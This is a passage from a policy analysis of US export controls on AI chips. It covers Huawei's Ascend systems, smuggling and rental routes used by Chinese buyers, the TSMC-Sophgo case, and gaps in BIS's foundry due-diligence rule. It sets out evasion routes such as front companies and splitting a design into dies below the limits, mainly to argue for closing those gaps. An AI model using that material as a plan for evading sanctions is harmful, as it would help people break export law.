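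Larger groups of processors are harder to connect evenly. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to link up to 8,192 Ascend 950s in 160 cabinets. Jin (2026), in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*, described the version shown in July 2026 as having 1,024 processors. Epoch AI explains that the full design joins eight groups of that size through a further layer of switches, where traffic from distant processors has to share links. Unlike CloudMatrix384, the full system doesn't have enough links for every processor to send at full speed at once. How much this slows a model depends on whether programmers can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring processors.

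Xu compared the Atlas 950 with the Nvidia system then called NVL144. Huawei's system would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, one Nvidia processor has the computing power of about 8.5 Ascend 950s. But Nvidia was then counting each die as a processor, and each package holds two dies. It has since renamed the system NVL72. Counted by package, one Nvidia processor matches about 17 Ascend 950s.

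### Electricity and output

More processors use more electricity. A 2025 estimate put the power draw of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 at about 560 kilowatts, against about 145 for Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72 Blackwell processors. Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the rack's computing power on 16-bit numbers, so it used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computation.

The newer chips have not closed this gap. Huawei sells a reduced version of the Ascend 950 on a card rated at up to 600 watts, or about 11 TPP per watt. The H100 delivers 23 at 700 watts, and the B300 delivers 40 at 1,400 watts. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. A government with plenty of power stations may accept the extra electricity use, but it also has to pay for the cooling, the buildings and the larger network.

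Sales suggest that Chinese customers accept it. Xu counted more than 300 of the 384-processor systems in September 2025. A year later, TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported more than 1,000 in use. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 910C had sold out there by August 2026, but that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

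Estimates of Huawei's output for 2026 vary by a factor of about two. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 two-die processors. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million processors and Nvidia 5.9 million. In computing power, that is equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would produce about a quarter as many processors as Nvidia, but less than 4 percent as much computing power.

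Low yields at SMIC probably don't explain the shortfall in 2026. Epoch AI's total includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. If 35 percent of the dies and 80 percent of the packages are good, SMIC would need about 4,400 wafers a month to make that many chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gave what it called a conservative estimate of 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. Even at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the Ascend 950 would use only about a fifth of that capacity. Huawei has made the dies small enough to tolerate a poor yield, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory is now the tighter limit.

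Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) quotes Huawei executive Yu Chengdong as saying that China's advanced foundry capacity cannot meet demand for both phone and AI chips. It also reports that prices quoted for one version of the Ascend 950 had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months, mainly because of memory costs. Yu's remark is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figure unless SMIC's usable capacity is well below its nominal capacity or other customers take most of it.

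### Stacking older dies

Dies can also be stacked. Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed in late 2025 that Chinese companies bond 14-nanometre logic dies directly to 18-nanometre memory dies, both of which China can make itself. This would increase bandwidth, because memory bonded to the face of a processor can connect across its whole area, while a processor normally receives data through its edges. Doubling a die's width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges. Such a chip would spend less time waiting for data, but its 14-nanometre transistors would use no less energy for each calculation.

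Huawei plans to stack logic on logic using LogicFolding, which divides a circuit between two layers so that some signals take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one. Huawei reports that its first folded phone processor, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre of chip and uses 41 percent less power. The phone business gives the company plenty of practice. It has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

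An AI processor is much harder to stack. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Bonding whole wafers also reduces yield, because the manufacturer cannot choose which dies to pair. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the two-layer stacks would work if the dies were the size of a phone processor, but only about 1 percent would work at 800 square millimetres. Bonding individual dies that have already passed a test avoids most of that loss, but it is slower and requires very precise placement.

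Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend processor until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack dies in 2028, on a 1.6-nanometre process. Both sides can use these packaging methods, and a company with better transistors gains at least as much from stacking dies as its rival does.

### Old dies and new dies

Matching the B300's TPP of about 56,000 in one package would take seven of Huawei's current Ascend 950s. Their 14 compute dies would have a combined area of 5,600 square millimetres, compared with about 1,600 for Nvidia's two. The largest packages that TSMC plans to offer in 2026 have room for about 4,700 square millimetres of silicon, including memory. TSMC plans packages with nearly twice the room in 2027, so size may stop being an obstacle, but heat would remain one, because at 11 units of TPP per watt the package would produce about 5,000 watts. For now, Huawei has to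 spread that much computing power over several networked packages.

The claim CSIS published is therefore right about rated computing power, if cost and electricity do not matter, and about some work that divides easily among many processors. It is wrong if "perform like" includes energy use or the amount of silicon needed. Packaging lets a manufacturer tolerate poor yields and build processors larger than one die, but it does not improve the transistors.

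The dies in the ten-piece H100, by contrast, already have advanced transistors. With 10 percent more area for the links, they would cover about 900 square millimetres, little more than half the processor silicon in a Blackwell package. The designer would have to manage ten dies instead of two and the buyer would still need HBM, but the processor would use somewhat more electricity than an H100, not several times as much. A Chinese buyer therefore has far more to gain from joining small TSMC dies than from joining SMIC dies.

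## How have restricted buyers obtained computing power so far?

Chinese companies have obtained restricted computing power mainly as finished chips. They bought chips made to fit just under the limits, smuggled more powerful ones, or used them in data centres abroad. No public case shows a buyer ordering dies below the limits and joining them in China, as we would expect if chiplets had already made the limits unenforceable. In the closest case, Huawei apparently obtained more than 2 million dies from TSMC through an intermediary, but each of those dies was above the limits by itself.

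Analysts compare these routes in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, put the computing power available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. The table combines ChinaTalk's figures with those on smuggling from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and those on Huawei's dies from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

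| Route | Period | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of the A800 and H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 155,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Legal purchases of the H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 224,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips and servers | Through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Data centres abroad | In use by early 2026 | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | ChinaTalk |
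| Purchases by subsidiaries abroad | May 2025 to May 2026 | Unknown, and partly included in the row above | None reliable |
| TSMC dies for Huawei | Until 2024 | About 580,000 once packaged | Calculated from CSIS and ChinaTalk |

### Chips just under the limit

Nvidia could produce the A800 quickly because it only had to alter finished A100s. Its chips contain electrical fuses that normally let it switch off defective parts, and industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia blew some of them to slow the A100's links. The H800 needed only a minor redesign. US officials had expected a chip for China to take years. Former officials said the government knew by December 2022 that the limits were not working, but BIS did not change them until October 2023. By then Chinese customers had bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s.

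They then bought about 1.5 million H20s. Each has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, so together they add up to 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their value for running trained models, which depends heavily on memory. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that work.

Nvidia also released a reduced version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China, the RTX 4090D. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) calculated a TPP of 5,285 for the original card, slightly above the 4,800 at which the controls apply to consumer chips.

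The January 2026 licensing policy reopened a legal route for the H200, but orders were still unconfirmed when ChinaTalk made its count in April.

### Smuggled chips and servers

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun only after the 2023 rule. Chinese buyers had little reason to smuggle while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because these chips were close enough to the A100 and H100. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, and each network gave evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million.

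Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers the figure to account for allegations that may be wrong and shipments that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption is that about 25 percent of diverted computing power has been detected, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

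The second method starts with sellers in China. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and makes similar assumptions for 2025. It then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000.

Averaging the two simulations, with more weight on the first, gives an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than the range from either method alone, partly because averaging smooths out extreme results. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty may be larger. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, since a rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent.

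Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion:

- **Supermicro.** US prosecutors accuse employees of this American server maker of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. They allege that most of these servers went on to China, and they specifically trace $510 million of them there.
- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI allows for anything between none and all of the missing 50,000 having reached China.

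The US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed in November 2026. They said Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company kept importing Nvidia chips after the listing.

Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure to calculate its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI took much of its second method from the same work.

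Trade records are a better check. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If smuggled AI servers account for the whole difference, and cost as much per unit of computing power as the Supermicro servers, they held about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a large amount for one country, and makes totals near the bottom of Epoch AI's range less likely.

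C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found far less in records that name the chips. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

### Subsidiaries and rented data centres

A company can also keep the chips outside China and use them over the internet. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips this way, but required a licence to sell those chips to their foreign subsidiaries.

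The second restriction's status became unclear in 2025. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the requirement to November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, but it did not make clear until 31 May 2026 that the older requirement still applied.

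Officials disagree about whether sales in between needed a licence. According to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, some worried that Chinese companies had bought Blackwell servers legally through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. By BIS's account, sellers needed a licence throughout.

The number of chips involved is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* gives a figure in the hundreds of thousands, but it comes from one unnamed source in a Hong Kong newspaper. ChinaTalk estimates that all the computing power Chinese companies use abroad is equivalent to about 410,000 Nvidia B200 processors. If the source is right, either subsidiaries own much of that total or the total is too low. The May guidance let legitimate data centres keep using chips they already had.

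Renting is easier to document because the companies had no legal reason to hide it. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk reached its total of 1.03 million by adding up known data centres and applying a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones.

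Companies seem able to use these data centres for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating with China, but a model trained entirely inside one data centre does not need a fast link to China. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia, and Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data.

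### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reported that the die matched one ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

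The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. That April, Cao relayed a report that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, 2025). Neither side appears to have announced a settlement since.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. The South China Morning Post put the number that matched Sophgo's design at nearly 3 million. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million are enough for a million processors. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of these processors survived packaging, which leaves 750,000. At ChinaTalk's rating of 0.77 H100-equivalents per processor, that comes to about 580,000 H100-equivalents, or about 860,000 if Huawei received 3 million dies.

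This one case may therefore have supplied about as much computing power as all smuggling through 2025. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs as domestic chips, but TSMC could have made most of the 1.9 million compute dies they contain, so China's own production may be smaller than that count suggests.

Huawei did assemble these processors from parts it obtained separately. It needed HBM as well as the dies, and CSIS's sources said Huawei had stockpiled enough for at least a year, mostly from Samsung. Huawei bought much of that memory before US restrictions on HBM sales to China began in December 2024.

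The compute dies, by contrast, exceeded both limits. Each has half of the 910C's TPP, or about 6,250, which is above the 4,800 limit. With an area of 665 square millimetres, each also has a density of about 9.4, above the 5.92 limit. Huawei's place on the Entity List also restricted its access to TSMC. The controls failed because TSMC didn't identify the real customer, so a lower TPP limit would not have helped. BIS responded with its January 2025 rule for foundries, and since November 2026 foundries can no longer rely on a customer's stated specifications (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

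### Did the limits work?

Gupta and colleagues argue that limits on hardware are futile because Chinese companies can train leading models on permitted chips. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. Tencent used well-known techniques to make the most of these chips, activating only part of the model for each input, calculating with 16-bit numbers and spreading the model's data across many processors.

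Gupta and colleagues' examination of Tencent's code supports part of this account. The code requires Nvidia data-centre processors from 2020 or later, a group that includes the restricted A100 and H100 as well as the H20, so the evidence that Tencent used H20s is Tencent's own statement. They also credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, although by the measure in the controls it has less than a sixth. For work limited by arithmetic speed, their comparison makes the H20 look like a much closer substitute than it is.

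Even if Tencent used only H20s for this model, other buyers clearly wanted more. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take almost the opposite view. They propose building mechanisms into AI chips that could verify or restrict how people use them, which would require a workable definition of an AI chip. They cite the October 2023 version of 3A090 as evidence that one is possible. In their view, it covered the relevant chips, so smuggling replaced legal workarounds. They also argue that better software doesn't make limits on computing power pointless, because a company with more chips can use the same software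 to train an even better model.

The timing supports them, but smuggling did not fully replace legal purchases. Chinese buyers obtained more computing power from H20s than they had from A800s and H800s, but it took more than six times as many chips. The 2023 limits therefore made legal purchases much less efficient but did not end them.

If buyers could easily join uncontrolled dies into an H100-class processor, they would have little reason to pay smugglers twice the normal price for a finished one. The amount of smuggling therefore suggests that, through 2025, joining small dies was slower, more expensive or less reliable than buying on the black market.

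### Why assembly is harder to detect

Smuggled chips are relatively visible because someone has to sell them. Reselling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so vendors advertise. CNAS, the research institute behind the 2024 estimate, found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces (CNAS 2025). Finished servers also have serial numbers that inspectors can check, although The Information reported that smugglers had copied the numbers onto other servers before inspections.

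A die made for one customer may have no public name, and it doesn't have to be resold if that customer also joins the dies into processors and uses them. TechInsights found the TSMC die only because it took apart a Huawei processor. By then, based on CSIS's figure of about 80 dies per wafer, TSMC had made at least 25,000 wafers of these dies.

A hidden order for small dies could be smaller than that. A wafer made on a mature TSMC process would yield about 60 working ten-piece H100s, after allowing for the links between dies. At that rate, about 11,000 wafers would match Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. TSMC has already filled an order more than twice that size without recognising the customer.

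A project on this scale would still leave some evidence, because the buyer would need several stacks of HBM for every processor, new software, and programmers to write it. Hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar processors are unlikely to go into use without anyone outside the company hearing of them, although a few thousand could.

Until recently, buyers also had easier options than designing a processor around small dies. They could smuggle chips, buy them through a subsidiary or rent them, and they had little need to smuggle while they could buy the H800. BIS restated the rule on subsidiaries in May 2026 and restricted large-scale renting in November. A new AI chip typically takes several years to develop, so a processor designed in response to those changes would probably not appear before 2028.

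## Can dies and wafers be controlled at the foundry?

A foundry can stop small dies from escaping the limits if it has to treat every advanced die as a possible AI chip. Since January 2025, BIS's foundry due diligence rule has required foundries to presume that an advanced logic die of any size is a 3A090.a chip until a company that BIS trusts shows otherwise. The rule works less well when a customer hides its owners or a trusted company passes on small dies, and it has no practical effect on dies made in China.

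### Why BIS stopped relying on stated performance

Before 2025, a foundry had to decide whether a design fell under 3A090 largely from the customer's own figures. Red Flag 19, a warning sign BIS had given foundries, was that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a licence, whatever performance the customer claimed. A foundry that saw this sign had to investigate, and if doubts remained, it was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

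BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the limits, and that the red flag did not help foundries with them. Bare dies were also a problem because they have no HBM and, as BIS admitted, can be "later packaged into products that exceed" the limits.

BIS therefore chose two measurements that companies in the supply chain can check without relying on the customer's claims about the chip's speed. The first is the process node, or generation of manufacturing process, which the foundry knows because it runs the process. The second is the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packaging company can work out together.

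A chip's manufacturing process and transistor count are poorer guides to its purpose than TPP. A large phone processor and a small AI processor can be made on the same process and have the same number of transistors. BIS dealt with this by making the presumption very broad and giving companies ways to overcome it.

### How the presumption works

A foundry or OSAT that wants to export, reexport or transfer a logic die must presume that it is a 3A090.a chip meant for data centres if the die is made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or has non-planar transistors. This applies whatever the die's size or computing power. Presuming data-centre use removes the exemption for consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800. A die with one tenth of an H100's computing power is therefore treated as a controlled chip when a foundry exports it, although its TPP of 1,580 is below every limit.

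The foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. An approved or authorised designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures put it outside 3A090.a.
2. The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An OSAT on BIS's approved list packages the die and makes the same attestation.

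Otherwise the company must treat the die as a 3A090.a chip, even if an ordinary customer says it isn't one, and get a licence wherever such a chip needs one.

For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The increases presumably make room for phone and laptop processors, which gain transistors with every generation. The January 2025 text gives no figure for 2028, so a company planning to ship a 33-billion-transistor chip that year can't be certain whether it will be under the limit. The text also apparently contains a wording error. Under one paragraph, foundries must presume that packages "below" the limits are restricted, where BIS's own explanation has "exceeding", though the intention is clear enough.

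US agencies vetted the 33 companies on the first list of approved designers before BIS published the rule. The list included Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Sony, but also Boeing and the payments company Block. Authorised designers do not need this vetting. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies, and neither they nor their ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country.

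An authorised designer must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry sends to BIS every quarter with the names and quantities of the chips it sold. A vetting form covers whether the company appears legitimate, whether any party is on a US screening list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a customer who overpays or a freight company listed as the final destination.

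CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the rule as a response to shell companies and intermediary design firms. The rule would have required TSMC to get a licence for Sophgo's order even if TSMC had believed everything Sophgo said and never suspected Huawei. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorised. Its 665-square-millimetre die would have passed the 30-billion-transistor threshold at a density of about 45 million per square millimetre, roughly half of what TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit.

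### Counting the transistors

BIS calculates the approximated transistor count of a die as

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

where the density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The aggregated approximated transistor count is the sum of these figures for all the logic dies in the package that are advanced enough to fall under the presumption. HBM stacks and dies made on older planar processes add nothing.

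The formula usually overestimates the transistor count, because designers rarely fill a die as densely as the process allows. If the result is below the limit, the foundry can stop there. In a close case, the foundry can, if its contract allows, run standard design-verification tools on the customer's GDS file to estimate the actual count.

The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre. Its TSMC process family can fit at most about 140 million, by a common estimate. For one tenth of the processor, or 81.4 square millimetres, the formula gives 11.4 billion transistors, while the design file would show about 8 billion.

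| Pieces in the package | Count by formula (billions) | Count from design file (billions) | TPP | Status of the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 8 | 1,580 | Outside 3A090 |
| 2 | 22.8 | 16 | 3,160 | 3A090.a, by density |
| 3 | 34.2 | 24 | 4,740 | 3A090.a, by density |
| 4 | 45.6 | 32 | 6,320 | 3A090.a, by TPP alone |
| 10 | 114 | 80 | 15,800 | 3A090.a, by TPP alone |

*An H100 divided into ten equal dies, ignoring the extra circuits for links.*

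By either method, the complete processor has far more than 30 billion transistors, so no honest foundry or approved OSAT could attest that it is under the limit. If the customer hires an unapproved packaging company, that company's attestation does not count. This blocks the simplest splitting scheme, in which an unknown customer orders small dies and has an unknown company join them.

The transistor count is less effective for packages of two or three pieces. Both packages are controlled under 3A090.a, but the two-piece package has fewer than 30 billion transistors by either counting method, and so does the three-piece package if the foundry uses the design file. The H100 has a TPP of about 198 per billion transistors, so a similar design would reach the main limit of 4,800 with about 24 billion. With just under 30 billion, its TPP would be about 5,900, more than a third of the H100's.

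BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor threshold would be an advanced AI processor. That is reasonable for an ordinary customer, but one trying to evade the controls can design a chip to stay below the threshold. An attestation removes only the presumption that the chip is controlled, and the performance limits still apply to the finished chip. In practice, though, the foundry must again rely on what the customer says about the chip's performance.

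### Split orders and the November 2026 amendment

A Chinese company could get around the transistor limit by setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, dividing its design into chips below the limit, and ordering them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The foundry or OSAT would attest to the correct transistor count, and only the customer's identity would be false.

The buyer receives separately packaged chips and has to connect them across a circuit board, where data moves much more slowly than between dies in one package. But eight chips at the transistor limit, each with as much computing power (TPP) per transistor as the H100, would together match the TPP of three H100s.

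In November 2026, BIS removed both attestation routes for designers in certain countries. According to 이, the change applies if the designer is located in, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in, one of two groups of places:

- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which are US lists of countries of concern
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries to which BIS extended licensing in the same rule

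BIS says it wants to oversee companies from such places that seek to use advanced factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the change affects only designers that are neither approved nor authorised, so Nvidia's chips are exempt even if its engineers work on them in Singapore.

An independent Singaporean designer now has to apply to BIS for approved status, because authorised status is open only to companies headquartered in Taiwan or the allied groups. Until BIS approves it, no attestation about its chips will overcome the presumption, however few transistors they have. A Chinese designer cannot obtain either status, so a foundry needs a licence to send it any logic die made at 16/14 nanometres or below, even one for a phone. Morales reported that TSMC had paused shipments to Chinese designers.

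The amendment makes the customer's identity more important than the transistor count. It deals with a front company in Malaysia by requiring US vetting, but does less about one in Taiwan or Europe. Such a company can still pass as an authorised designer by concealing its Chinese ownership, although it has to give false answers to the vetting questions and BIS receives a record of its purchases.

### The enforcement dispute after May 2025

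The presumption has an effect only where a 3A090.a chip needs a licence. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule required one everywhere. In May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce that rule, which left unclear whether a foundry still needed a licence to send a presumed AI chip to, for example, a front company in Malaysia.

Critics said the uncertainty allowed Chinese companies to order AI chips at TSMC through front companies. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, raised the problem in June 2026, just after BIS clarified its rule on selling finished chips to Chinese subsidiaries. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, then asked BIS to address custom chips directly, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). They argued that the gap would "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to computing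 power.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that a manufacturer would break US law by supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. Senator Elizabeth Warren acknowledged this in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), but wrote that the gap in the foundry rule "remains open today". A Senate Banking Committee (2026) press release criticised Kessler for not confirming that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. Kessler's answer was correct, but a ban on supplying front companies helps only if the foundry recognises them. The presumption was supposed to work even when the foundry did not recognise them.

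There is little evidence that Chinese companies used the gap. Warren relied on a report that the gap "may be allowing" an unknown number of chips to reach Beijing. John Moolenaar (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August that, as far as the committee knew, foundries including TSMC had followed the rule. He asked BIS whether it had found any diversion and urged it to settle the rule's meaning before a foundry adopted the looser reading. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) told its clients that the due diligence rule remained in effect.

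Foundries had reasons to be careful. TSMC was already facing a possible penalty over Sophgo's order. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) points out that BIS's position on companies with Chinese parents also exposes sellers to penalties for past transactions. A foundry that relied on the looser reading would have risked a penalty if BIS later discovered who owned its customer.

Moolenaar proposed that BIS either issue guidance confirming the worldwide requirement for foundries, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and OSATs. The November rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule, but BIS's summary mentions no separate worldwide requirement. The summary lists licence requirements for particular destinations, for companies with parents in D:5 countries or Macau, and for certain data centres.

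Unless another part of the rule fills the gap, a foundry could send a presumed AI chip to a customer in Japan without a licence, provided it didn't know that the customer had a Chinese parent company or that the chip was for a restricted use. The foreign direct product rule would not prevent this, because it determines which foreign-made chips come under US rules, not where they need a licence. The amendment would then have made the presumption harder to overcome but relevant in fewer places.

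### The deadline for authorised designers

BIS meant authorised status to be temporary. Under the original rule, a designer from an allied country kept it automatically until 13 April 2026. After that, the designer had to apply for approved status, and could remain authorised for only 180 days after applying.

A few days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. BIS said that companies needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers from allied countries.

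Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions a new date, so in early December 2026 allied designers can apparently still use authorised status without having applied, but only until the end of the month. A company that applies on 31 December would keep that status until 29 June 2027.

The rule is less clear for companies that applied early. The control text counts the 180 days from the application date, so a company that applied in June 2026 would use them up before the new deadline. On a literal reading, that company would lose its status in January unless BIS had approved it by then. In its summary of the extension, however, BIS describes the 180 days as starting after the deadline.

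The change will make it harder for chip designers to hide who owns them, because every designer that wants to keep its trusted status will have to submit to US vetting. It could also cause a legitimate young company to lose its easiest access to a foundry because BIS is slow.

### Counting wafers instead of chips

A limit on wafers would avoid the problem of deciding where one chip ends and another begins. Dividing a processor into ten dies leaves the total silicon area almost the same, and at its yields TSMC gets about 60 working H100-class processors from a wafer either way.

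A wafer count can therefore be converted into computing power. If a wafer yields sixty processors with a TPP of 15,800 each, their combined TPP is about 950,000. About 13 such wafers would reach the November rule's data-centre threshold of 12,000,000. Foundries already count their wafers, so the measurement would cost them very little.

But a wafer count does not show what the customer will do with the dies. A phone processor might measure 137 square millimetres, the size in Epoch AI's Huawei example. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, one wafer gives about 400 good dies of that size, so ten million phones require about 25,000 wafers. TSMC made at least that many wafers for Sophgo in Huawei's largest known evasion of the controls, so volume alone would not have distinguished it from an order for a moderately successful phone.

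A quota on Chinese customers would be either too loose or very disruptive. A hidden order of 11,000 wafers would be enough to match the estimated total of smuggled chips, but a quota low enough to prevent that order would also stop a company from making processors for five million phones. The quota would not cover a front company outside China, and a buyer with several front companies could divide the order among them.

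Volume is more useful for checking a customer's claims. The House Select Committee on China puts the value of Sophgo's wafers at about $500 million. If TSMC had compared that order with the products Sophgo was visibly selling, it would have had reason to ask where 2 million server-size dies had gone. BIS already has some of the data it would need for this check, because foundries send it quarterly reports of quantities for authorised designers, though not for approved designers.

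BIS could also apply its transistor formula to a customer's total orders for a quarter instead of to a single package. Splitting a design into smaller chips would then not avoid the limit, because the total would stay the same. With an adjustment for transistor density, old-process and new-process wafers would not count equally. Quarterly orders above a set total could trigger an inspection or a request for sales records, without requiring a licence for every large customer.

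The closest existing rule to a foundry quota covers finished chips. The January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants who want to sell chips such as the H200 to China to state how many units they have shipped in the United States, and it caps shipments to China at half the US volume. Applicants must also certify that the sales will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity away from them. BIS can enforce those conditions because the seller is applying for a licence and must disclose its records, whereas a foundry quota would have to work on customers who are trying to avoid applying.

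### Small dies from trusted designers

The designer route does not limit the number of transistors in the final package. The designer has to state the TPP and performance density of "the IC", and BIS uses that term for unpackaged dies as well as finished chips. A trusted designer could therefore truthfully state that a die equal to a tenth of an H100 has a TPP of 1,580 and is not a 3A090.a chip. That would overcome the presumption, even if the designer planned to join ten of these dies.

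The presumption also applies only to foundries and OSATs. Once the designer has the dies, only the ordinary numerical limits apply to its own exports. Each small die is below those limits, so 3A090 still has a gap for small dies exported by trusted designers.

Large approved designers have little reason to exploit this gap. Nvidia would risk removal from the list and a criminal case for sales it could make more easily with a licence. A small authorised designer with hidden Chinese backing has much less to lose. BIS could close the gap by requiring trusted designers to report the final package's performance and name the company that will assemble it whenever they order bare dies.

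### Dies the rule does not reach

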